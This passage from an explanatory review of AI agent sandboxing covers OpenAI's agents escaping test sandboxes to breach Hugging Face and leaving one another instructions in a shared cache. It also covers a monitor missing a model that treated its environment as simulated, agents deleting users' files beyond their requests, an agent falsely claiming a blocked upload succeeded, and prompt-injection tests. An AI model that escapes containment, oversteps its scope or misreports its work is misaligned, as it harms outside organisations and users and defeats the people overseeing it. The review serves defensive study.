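| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which they traced to ExploitGym agents and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
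| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and agents had administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the known routes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an attack, issued the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity linked to the package service | Stopped ExploitGym, found the link and told Hugging Face |

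In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes that the team did nothing about the first sign. He also criticizes the July repair, comparing it to a sticking plaster. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, having found another way through the same service. When the repair was made, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

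Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's response, so most of what is known about the delay comes from OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a less favourable New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives by email about poor monitoring of models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

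### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI moved all workloads in this research environment into microVMs, initially blocked all their outgoing connections, and cut off their access to Artifactory, which it later removed from the environment. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage.

Its longer-term plan puts two independent layers of network control around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of machines, so that a single failure is no longer enough to let a model out. A monitoring program also reads the models' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff identified the test causing the alert and let the test continue.

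In its August report, OpenAI also bars high-risk work from accessing the internet, directly or through another service, except for a cache of web content that some tasks need. OpenAI was still developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, and others that let staff halt all evaluations of a given type. A faster way to halt evaluations would have made no difference on 27 June, because nobody decided to halt them. The company was therefore also drafting a protocol that specifies which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to pause the work.

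The problem continued despite these measures. Green reports that in September, OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent reaching a chatbot outside the environment.

### Four causes and what a better sandbox would change

Misconfiguration caused Anthropic's incidents, and a better sandbox addresses that problem almost completely. An environment that blocks every connection by default would have been safe despite the misunderstanding between the two companies. A short test before each run, to confirm that the sandbox couldn't reach an outside address, would have exposed the mistake in April or earlier.

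**Shared services** are harder to secure. Stronger container isolation would not have closed OpenAI's gap, because the agents used a connection the sandbox allowed, just as files in the Cowork case left through an approved domain. On 9 July an agent did break out of its container into the surrounding virtual machine. OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet, and it then got out through the package service. Giving each run its own copy of the service, preloaded with the packages it needs, would stop agents from exchanging messages through it and close the route out. It would also take more storage and upkeep, and agents would have to do without any package that wasn't preloaded.

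**Unpatched software** let agents escape a container on 19 July and take control of the host machine, using a known flaw in the Linux kernel. Green notes that the flaw had been public for weeks and that OpenAI had not fixed it when it rebuilt the package service. Installing the patch promptly would have closed this route, and a microVM would have put another kernel between the agents and the host. The agents reached Hugging Face by a different route, using previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so there was no patch to install.

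Virtual machines also have flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped one, and concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot hold an agent with strong hacking skills. Even an ordinary feature such as a display gives the agent more to attack. OpenAI's second network layer is a sensible precaution in case the first fails.

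**Unanswered alarms** are mostly a human problem, though a sandbox can provide better alarms. CoSAI argues that operators learn nothing from a boundary that blocks actions silently. It recommends alerts for refused connections and for attempts to change the sandbox's settings, with records kept where the agent cannot alter them. Anthropic lacked such alarms, and real-time monitoring would have helped. OpenAI had one on 27 June, and its staff investigated it correctly but let the run continue.

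### Green's question about connected agents

Green asks whether sandboxing is enough when agents can reach each other. In test runs, OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but they left one another instructions in a shared cache, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green imagines different people's personal agents doing the same through email, Slack and shared documents. That would supply both parts of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. One part is text that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that carries the text to the next one. OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on self-copying instructions, but at the end of September Green knew of no case outside the laboratory.

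Putting each agent in its own sandbox would not prevent this, because every agent would be using a channel its owner had allowed. Many coding agents already have such a channel, since they read issues on a project's website and write comments that other agents may read.

Some argue that ordinary isolation and monitoring would have prevented the published incidents. Anthropic takes this view of its own cases. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, security specialist Thomas Ptacek said he thought an open-weight model from 2025 with a suitable harness could have escaped the same way. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

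Both companies made these judgements afterwards, when they knew what to look for. Anthropic also tested its monitors on the recorded incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and the checker in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This failure supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the auto mode checker.

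Outside researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

The reply is convincing for test environments. Anthropic's exercises did not need the internet, and ExploitGym's agents did not need to share a package service. The reply is much weaker for an agent whose job is to read and answer messages, because closing the channel would stop it from doing that job. Such an agent needs limits on what it may do after reading a message, such as which credentials it can use and whom it can write to, and some harmful text will still get through.

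### Limits that broke and limits that users misread

Most developers run agents on their own projects, where failures look different. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Ting Yan (2026) studied public complaints on GitHub about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A search found 1,161 issues, and a script ranked them by how clearly they described an action with consequences, an expectation of control and an attempt to recover. Yan screened 106 issues and reconstructed 30 episodes, 14 from Claude Code, 12 from Codex and four from Gemini CLI. For each episode, Yan compared the limit the user had relied on with what the software demonstrably enforced.

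| What went wrong | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The user understood an enforced limit correctly, and it failed | 3 |
| The limit worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part enforced it | 17 |
| The user relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it | 5 |
| The user did not know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 |

One of the three broken limits was a set of 14 rules in Gemini CLI that forbade dangerous commands, including deleting a Git branch. The program listed the rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice. Another was a Codex filter on the environment variables that commands could read. A cached copy of the settings restored the excluded variables.

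In one example from the larger group, a Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders. Claude Code loaded those rules only when the agent opened a file with the dedicated reading tool. The agent edited files through shell commands instead, so the rules never loaded, and a corrupted file reached the project's history and backups before the user noticed. The user needed to know that the rules covered only one way of opening a file, and making them more reliable would not have helped.

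The five cases of trusted instructions resemble the PocketOS deletion, which involved Cursor's standing instructions. A sandbox rule could replace some of these instructions, but enforcing "show me first, then delete", which one Gemini CLI user wrote before losing thousands of notes, would require a permission prompt.

Nobody in the 30 episodes noticed a problem before the action began, and in 16 of them, the user noticed only after the damage. Stopping the agent contained the problem fully in six episodes and partly in eight.

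Yan classified all the episodes alone, with an AI assistant proposing some of the categories, and did not do a planned second classification to check for consistency. Most of the explanations rest on the user's account or on someone else reproducing the fault. Yan confirmed three in the source code, and a maintainer confirmed one more. The split between 17 and three is therefore better evidence that misread limits are a real problem than of how much more common they are than broken ones. The ranking also favoured long reports describing the user's confusion, which users who have misread a limit may be more likely to write.

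### Why incident reports give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tasks in which a failure could have happened. Anthropic's July figures seem to include both numbers. Its three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

But that search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell nearly 3,000-fold because Anthropic had counted more transcripts, most of them from quite different work.

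Neither figure includes undetected failures, and several victims had noticed nothing. Yan's episodes come from everyday use, but GitHub contains only what users chose to report, and nobody knows how many sessions had no problems.

The tests also differed from ordinary work in ways that are hard to correct for. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with Codex's normal harness and instructions. But some of the earliest trouble at OpenAI came from an agent whose task did not involve an attack. In a training run on 8 May, it had to complete a spreadsheet, could not open the linked files because it was offline, and tried to break into the package service to reach them. OpenAI had not intended to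 make the task impossible, and files are often missing in ordinary projects too.

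## How much completed work the restrictions cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much useful work a sandbox's restrictions prevent. It tested twelve models on the same 89 tasks under three security policies.

### Terminal-Bench under three policies

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of command-line jobs for agents, such as compiling a program, recovering lost work in Git or setting up a web server. Each task has a time limit, and a program called a verifier checks the result. Davidovich and colleagues ran every model three times on every task under each policy, for a total of 9,612 trials.

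The first policy, control, gives the agent root access (full administrator rights), an open internet connection and a writable file system. The second, non-root, removes only root access. The third, NIST-derived high, is named after a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also removes root access, and it makes the system folders and most of the home folder read-only, though agents can still read files anywhere. All traffic goes through a proxy with an allowlist of 205 domains, which is adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web, with nothing added for particular tasks.

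Nobody tells the agent about these limits or is there to approve an exception. The agent receives only ordinary errors, such as a refused download or a read-only file system.

These conditions differ from a sandbox on a developer's own computer, where an agent normally runs as an ordinary user. The non-root condition is therefore a closer baseline than the control condition. The strict policy also restricts network access less than Codex's default, which gives commands none. The official solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks download something, so Codex's default could affect more tasks than the strict policy does.

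### Results for twelve models

Each model ran in one harness: Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex for OpenAI's, Grok Build for xAI's Grok 4.5, and Terminus-2 for the other four. The results therefore describe each model together with its harness. Each cell in the table gives the share of trials that succeeded and the average cost of one pass through all 89 tasks. The last column shows how far the success rate fell from control to the strict policy on the 82 tasks that remained possible.

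| Model | Control | Non-root | NIST-derived high | Points lost on 82 possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9%, $45.59 | 72.3%, $50.49 | 74.2%, $58.88 | 3.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0%, $46.20 | 73.0%, $81.59 | 74.9%, $123.49 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0%, $24.60 | 65.2%, $29.46 | 63.3%, $30.27 | 9.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0%, $316.44 | 65.9%, $317.68 | 67.8%, $375.30 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5%, $215.26 | 68.2%, $213.05 | 65.2%, $290.11 | 6.1 |
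| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9%, $123.44 | 62.9%, $147.31 | 63.3%, $164.23 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4%, $113.89 | 60.3%, $135.58 | 55.1%, $138.21 | 13.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4%, $30.12 | 59.6%, $36.46 | 55.8%, $39.40 | 13.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3%, $24.93 | 60.3%, $32.45 | 54.7%, $36.62 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9%, $13.28 | 56.6%, $14.25 | 53.9%, $15.41 | 12.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6%, $19.34 | 46.8%, $35.03 | 44.2%, $26.26 | 10.9 |
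| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9%, $19.82 | 45.3%, $29.77 | 40.4%, $26.63 | 11.8 |

Every model completed less work and cost more under the strict policy than in the control condition. Claude Fable 5's row combines results from two models, because Anthropic's safety system passed about 30% of its requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

The success rankings change little under the strict policy. Grok 4.5 overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.7 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs, and the two tie on the 82 possible tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra falls from joint third to joint fifth. Differences this small mean little with three trials per task. The change in cost matters more when choosing a model. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost about the same in the control condition, but under the strict policy Grok 4.5 costs more than twice as much for nearly the same success rate.

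The cost per completed task reflects both the higher bills and the drop in completed tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna's bill rose by only 16%, but it completed a quarter fewer tasks, so each completed task cost about 55% more. The increase was about 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 193% for Grok 4.5.

Average success across the twelve models fell from 73.7% in the control condition to 61.4% in the non-root condition and 59.4% under the strict policy. Most of the loss came from removing root access. The limits on files and the network lowered success by only two more points, but they would probably reduce it more if applied alone, because some of the tasks they affect had already failed for lack of root.

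### Impossible tasks and missed alternatives

To find out which failures were unavoidable, Davidovich and colleagues replayed each task's official solution under the strict policy. The official solutions still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32, they wrote new solutions that reached the same result without breaking the policy.

The other seven tasks have no permitted solution. Six require the agent to install or configure something in a place the policy makes read-only. For example, one asks for a finished program in a system folder. The seventh, `count-dataset-tokens`, needs a file available only from Hugging Face, which is not on the allowlist. Even a better model could not complete these tasks unless someone changed the task or the policy, for instance by accepting a different folder or allowing one more domain.

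Thirteen trials of `count-dataset-tokens` passed anyway because the agents submitted the correct number, which was all the verifier checked. In the trial the paper describes, the download had failed and the agent had not counted any tokens. The model may have seen the answer in training.

Some losses came from the verifiers. One task asks the agent to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. Under the strict policy, agents built it in the folder named in the task, but the verifier checked only where an administrator would have installed it, so every trial failed. With a corrected verifier, 80.6% of trials passed, compared with 97.2% in the control condition.

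In the remaining cases, the agents had a permitted route but did not complete it. One task uses the statistics language R to run a sampling program called Stan. In 31 of 36 trials, the proxy refused requests to R's main package servers. The agents tried other servers until they found the package on a permitted one, and nearly all of them then computed the right answers. But each agent set the package's location only in its own script. The verifier opened a fresh R session, which could not find the package, so all 36 trials failed. In the control condition, 88.9% of trials passed. A small wrapper script that pointed every session to the package would have solved the problem.

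Based on the published figures, the average loss of 14 points comprises roughly six points from the seven impossible tasks, one from the faulty verifiers and seven from tasks that had a permitted solution. "Failure to adapt" is a slightly harsh name for the loss on this last group, because the people who wrote the alternative solutions knew the policy, while the agents had to infer it from error messages before their time ran out.

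Replaying the official solutions also predicted well where the losses would occur. On the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked, the success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to 2.6 times its control level. The replay needs no agent, so it can identify the tasks where losses are likely before anyone pays for a model.

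Agents rarely gave up on the 82 possible tasks. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. An organisation that introduces a strict policy can therefore expect agents to use more time and money before they fail.

### Building Caffe without root access

One task, `caffe-cifar-10`, shows how the restrictions reduce completed work. The agent has to build Caffe, an older machine-learning program, and train a model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled images.

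1. Caffe depends on other software libraries. The official solution installs them for the whole machine, which requires root access and writable system folders. The strict policy refuses both.
2. Another route is permitted. The agent can put the libraries in a private folder inside the workspace and build Caffe against those copies.
3. The official solution then downloads the images from a site outside the allowlist, and the proxy refuses the request.
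4. The same images are available from GitHub, which is on the allowlist.
5. The verifier already looks in the workspace, so it accepts a private build.

Davidovich and colleagues ran this task 100 times under the control condition and 100 times under the strict policy, using GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex. The strict policy cut the success rate from 90% to 29% and tripled the median cost of a run. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. If the median is a fair guide to the average, total spending per successful run rose about ninefold.

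They did the same with another task, building the verified C compiler CompCert. Its median cost also nearly tripled, but the success rate stayed at 84%. A team that looked only at success rates would have missed the increase.

The researchers read all 200 runs under the strict policy and attributed 97% of the increase to building workarounds, such as compiling tools from source or finding substitute data. Repeating blocked requests contributed little. This finding covers two tasks and one model, and other models may waste more on repetition.

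### Denials and retries

Davidovich and colleagues also counted how often the environment refused an action. Complete records exist for 2,051 of the 3,204 trials under the strict policy, and 675 of those 2,051 contain at least one denial. Network denials appeared in 500 trials, denials of administrator privileges in 283 and file-system denials in 158. These counts add up to more than 675 because some trials had more than one kind of denial.

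Trials with at least one network denial averaged 10.5 of them, compared with an average of 1.4 privilege denials in trials with at least one of those. About 62% of the network denials were retries of a destination the proxy had already refused, and one trial included 86 retries of a single destination. Many of these retries may not have been the model's decision, since package installers retry failed downloads automatically.

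On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, failing trials had 2.7 times as many denials as passing ones. This association doesn't show that denials caused the failures, because hard tasks may produce more of both. Denial counts also miss cases where an agent foresees a limit and avoids it. On the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked, passing trials had slightly more denials than failing ones.

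Retries can also be part of a harness's design. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a test of 112 single file operations, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code averaged 1.0 tool calls per task and Codex 1.8. Codex first tried each command in its sandbox and, if that failed, asked the user for approval and reran it outside. Gemini CLI averaged 2.9 calls because it retried after refusals. It completed only 75% of the tasks, mostly because its rules blocked paths outside the project.

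Clearer error messages can reduce the effort agents waste on blocked commands. When Cursor's developers tested their sandbox, agents often repeated a blocked command without requesting the permission it needed. The developers then changed the command's output to name the restriction responsible and sometimes suggest asking for more access. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that agents then recovered much better and that scores on Cursor's internal benchmark improved significantly, but they give no figures.

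*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports the effect of explaining each denial to agents whose tool calls pass through a rule checker instead of a coding sandbox. Across five models, explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions for which agents then met the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. Agents in *Permission Denied* received no explanation, so the losses reported there may be somewhat higher than in a harness that explains its limits, but these results give little reason to expect a large difference.

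### Blocking attacks and losing uploads

*Permission Denied* measures how much completed work is lost under a policy but does not test whether the policy prevents harm. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured both on small repository tasks they wrote themselves. Some tasks contained hidden instructions to leak a secret or change a protected file, and the others were harmless. One open-weight model attempted each task twice under five setups.

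The strict sandbox had no network connection and made protected files read-only. The guard was a set of rules that checked each proposed tool call. The mediator was a program outside the sandbox that sent approved requests for the agent. The table shows the number of runs, not tasks, and the eight harmless runs in the first set come from four tasks.

| Setup | First set: runs with attack harm | First set: harmless runs completed | Second set: runs with attack harm | Second set: harmless runs completed |
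|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Strict sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Sandbox, guard and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

All the harmless runs that failed under the strict sandbox needed to upload something. In the first set, the same task failed twice. In the second, all twelve runs that needed the network failed, and all twelve that worked only with local files succeeded. The completion rates of 75% and 50% therefore mostly reflect how many upload tasks Singh and Srinivasa wrote. A team whose agents never upload anything might complete just as much work under the strict sandbox.

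The mediator restored every upload but also let secrets out. It checked each request's destination but not its contents, the same weakness Anthropic found in Cowork's proxy. Adding a content check stopped the leaks in the first set but missed two in the second.

A stricter content check again blocked useful work. In a separate test of twelve runs, Singh and Srinivasa let the mediator send only messages that exactly matched one of a few permitted ones. The mediator blocked both attempts to send secrets, but it also blocked both harmless reports because the model had written a line break in a different form. After each of the four refusals, the agent falsely claimed to have published the report. A more flexible rule then allowed both harmless reports and still blocked both attacks, but this test had only four runs and one permitted message.

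No harm occurred in the strict sandbox, but this is also limited evidence that it is safe. Zero harmful runs out of 14 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19% on these tasks, and zero out of 36 with a rate as high as 8%. The attacks did not adapt to the defences, and some never worked even without controls. The study provides stronger evidence that restoring a connection for useful work can also let an attacker use it.

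### Time saved by fewer interruptions

Despite these losses, a sandbox lets an agent run more commands without asking the user. Anthropic reports an 84% reduction in prompts, but this is its own count for its own product. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. They say this saves users hours of review, but publish no measurement of the time saved.

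Independent evidence supports the claim that sandboxing reduces interruptions. Across the 112 file operations in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Codex with its sandbox on needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code, 1.3 for GitHub's Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini CLI. For operations inside the project, Codex never interrupted the user, while Claude Code did so 0.8 times per task. The products also differ in their models and approval rules, so the sandbox may not explain the whole difference. The study did not time the responses.

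In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) timed 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, such as booking travel. People who approved every action spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per prompt. Another group first wrote standing rules for what the assistant could do. They saw 39% fewer prompts but still spent 129 seconds, including the time to write the rules. The estimated saving was 13 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

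Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not make participants more careful. Participants with standing rules approved 67% of the prompts for actions outside the assigned task, compared with 40% among those who reviewed each action individually. The groups did not see exactly the same prompts, because the rules had already allowed or blocked some actions.

Yan's figure of eight seconds allows a rough comparison with the work that a sandbox costs:

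net time saved per task = prompts avoided × time per prompt − added chance of failure × time to repair a failure

On the 50 Terminal-Bench tasks whose official solution still worked, the strict policy raised the chance of failure by two percentage points. If a developer needs an hour to finish a task the agent failed, that adds a little over a minute of developer time per task on average, which the sandbox would offset by avoiding nine prompts per task. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the policy raised the chance of failure by about 16 points. That adds more than nine minutes per task on average, so the sandbox would have to avoid about 70 prompts per task.

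The sandbox could therefore save time on work that fits the policy, but probably not on work that needs system-wide installation or unlisted websites, unless someone adjusts the policy first. The calculation leaves out the extra model costs and the harm that the sandbox prevents. It also counts each prompt as eight seconds of reading, although an agent can sit idle for much longer while its user is away. None of these studies compared developers' working time with and without a sandbox.

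Developers' accounts suggest that the seconds spent on prompts are only part of the burden. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Removing prompts that developers barely read would save little time but would still spare them the interruption.

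A sandbox that does not suit the work can also fail to protect users, because some of them turn it off. Of the 290 user reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 41 involved such a sandbox, for example one that blocked tests, builds or access to a graphics processor. Some users turned the sandbox off altogether after repeated requests to rerun commands outside it. Similarly, one Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

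## How results vary between models and between the programs that run them

Singh and Srinivasa's strict sandbox prevented every attack in their tests, but they tried it with only one model. A team using another model needs to know whether the same limits would apply to that model's commands and whether the model would behave similarly within them.

The sandbox's limits apply to any model, provided that every command passes through them. When a command tries to open a file, the kernel checks the path against the sandbox's rules. It receives no information about which model wrote the command, so it cannot treat two models differently. An egress proxy checks host names against its allowlist in the same way.

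Behaviour does not carry over between models in this way. Under the same policy, two models can cause different amounts of harm inside the workspace, run into the sandbox boundary at different rates and finish different amounts of work. Davidovich and colleagues found that their strictest policy lowered task success by between 7.1 and 18.3 points, depending on the model. A sandbox reduces the damage from a failure whatever the model, but estimating expected harm also requires measuring how likely each model is to fail.

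### When a limit covers every model

Some harnesses, including OpenCode, run commands without a sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues also list Mistral Vibe and Pi. Pi's developers document why they left a sandbox out, and users can add extensions that run its tools in Anthropic's sandbox software or in a QEMU microVM. Moving the same open-weight model from Codex CLI to OpenCode therefore removes the sandbox. Running the whole harness inside a container or virtual machine avoids this problem.

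If a second model decides which commands may run outside the sandbox, the protection again depends on a model's judgement.

The same limit may hold better against some models than others. A model that is good at finding software flaws has a better chance of escaping, as GPT-5.6-Cyber did from the virtual machine in Schneier's report. This difference matters less for accidental harm, because any model that tries to write outside its workspace without exploiting a flaw gets the same refusal.

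### The same models in four harnesses

OVEREAGER-BENCH, the source of the cleanup example, compares how often different combinations of model and harness go beyond a harmless request. Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios and ran them about 7,500 times in all, using 15 combinations of four harnesses and six base models. It works as follows:

1. Each scenario has a request, a small folder of files and one or more traps. A trap is a rule that detects a specific out-of-scope action, such as deleting `.env.old`.
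2. Before accepting a scenario, the researchers check it against three scripted imitations of an agent, from cautious to overeager. The overeager script has to trigger at least one trap that the cautious one avoids.
3. During a run, the test software records shell commands and the harness's own tool calls, and it compares the files before and after.
4. The run counts as overeager if at least one trap fires.

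Three of the models ran in all four harnesses. The table shows the share of overeager runs for each, and the last column shows the share of tasks completed.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

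Sonnet 4.6's rate ranges from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code. It is the worst of the three models in Claude Code and the best in Codex CLI, so a ranking of models from one harness would mislead someone using the other. In Gemini CLI, the differences between the three models are small enough to be due to chance. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the other harnesses, so its low rates did not come from doing less.

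The 27.7% figure probably comes from a smaller sample than most figures in the table. The paper gives 500 runs for each Claude Code combination, but 27.7% of 500 is not a whole number. The other figures for this combination, including 14 critical traps and at least one critical trap in 8.8% of runs, fit a sample of 159. With 159 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 21% to 35%, still far above the rate in OpenHands.

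Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands to the program asking the user before continuing. This explanation is doubtful because they turned off confirmations in OpenHands too. In one run they describe, OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted a folder without asking, although the folder contained a file with an instruction not to delete it. OpenHands' instructions or tools may explain the difference, but they did not test these separately.

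Some measurement choices favour OpenHands, but they don't explain the whole gap. The researchers left out OpenHands runs that ran out of time, 12 with GLM-4.6 and 15 with MiniMax-M2.7. Counting all of those runs as overeager would raise the rates to 6.8% and 3.2%, still lower than in any other harness. The traps also produce false alarms. Human reviewers agreed with 19 of 25 flagged runs in a sample, and the errors were concentrated in one category in which no OpenHands runs were flagged.

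A harness that does better on average across 24 kinds of overeager action can also do worse on one of them. On cleanup tasks, GLM-4.6 went too far in 10 of 25 runs in OpenHands but only two of 25 in Claude Code, so a team that mostly wants an agent to tidy folders would choose the wrong harness if it relied on the overall averages.

### The rise from 0.0% to 17.1%

In this paper's best-known result, removing a short statement of what the user had authorised raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. Rashidi reports this as a result for Claude Code, which is correct but incomplete, because Claude Code was running GLM-4.6 rather than one of Anthropic's models.

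The result comes from a pilot set of 76 scenarios, which Qu and colleagues ran with and without the statement. GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the runs with the statement and in 13 without it. Removing the statement raised the rate of overstepping from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. All three models therefore overstepped more often without the statement, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' later finding that agents stay within a scope that the user has spelled out.

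The size of the effect is much less certain. When the researchers regenerated the pilot scenarios with a different random seed, the rate for MiniMax-M2.7 without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the full benchmark, which also varied the wording, files and traps, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs with no stated limits and 11.8% with explicit ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

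### A follow-up in which OpenHands was worst

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study by the same seven researchers, used a different method. It tested every combination of four harnesses and five base models, with 500 runs for each. Of the 10,000 runs, 19.51% were overeager under the new scoring rule.

| Harness | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average |
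|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 8.0% | 23.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 16.8% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 23.0% | 14.0% | 6.4% | 11.2% | 25.8% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 15.0% | 6.8% | 4.8% | 11.0% | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 57.2% | 33.0% | 22.6% | 42.8% | 25.2% | 36.2% |

Qu and colleagues calculated that the harness explains 56.1% of the variation among these 20 rates, the model 20.8%, and the interaction between them 23.1%. An interaction means that the effect of changing the model depends on the harness. For instance, GLM-5 has a lower rate than Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code but a higher one in the other three harnesses.

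Interactions like this also appear outside coding. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on general safety questions with three different programs around them. Two of the programs made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a task into parts and combines the answers, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on a test of whether models flatter users. These changes almost cancel out when the two models' results are averaged.

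The harness's 56.1% share of the variation depends heavily on OpenHands, because the averages for the other three harnesses are within five points of one another. Repeating the calculation on the published rates without OpenHands cuts the harness's share to about 9%, while the model explains more than half of the variation and the interaction between model and harness explains just over a third. The study is therefore good evidence that OpenHands behaved differently in this setup, but weak evidence that harnesses in general matter more than models.

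### Why OpenHands moved from lowest to highest

OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study and the highest in the second. Sonnet 4.6's rate in OpenHands rose from 1.1% in the first study to 42.8% in the second, so newer models cannot explain the reversal. Differences in the scoring rule, the choice of scenarios or the setup may explain it.

The first study counted only traps, while the second also counted any run that ended with a file added to or removed from the workspace. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule counts changes a user would have accepted. As written, it would flag an agent that only created a script the user had requested. The rule seems to account for most of the headline rate, since traps alone fired in an average of only 1.6% to 6.5% of runs, depending on the stage of the study.

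The second study also chose scenarios to provoke overeager behaviour. After each batch of ten runs, a program directed later runs towards the groups of scenarios that had set off the most traps, while keeping a minimum number of runs for each kind of action. Every scenario also included added pressure, such as an urgent deadline, extra bait files or the sentence "Feel free to clean up anything else". That sentence arguably widens what the user has authorised, so some of these runs may not have been overeager.

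These changes would tend to raise the rates, but they applied to all four harnesses. The three OpenHands rates in both studies rose by 33 to 53 points, while the other nine changed by between −8 and +11. The trap rate also stayed flat as each set of runs progressed, so the adaptive selection probably contributed little.

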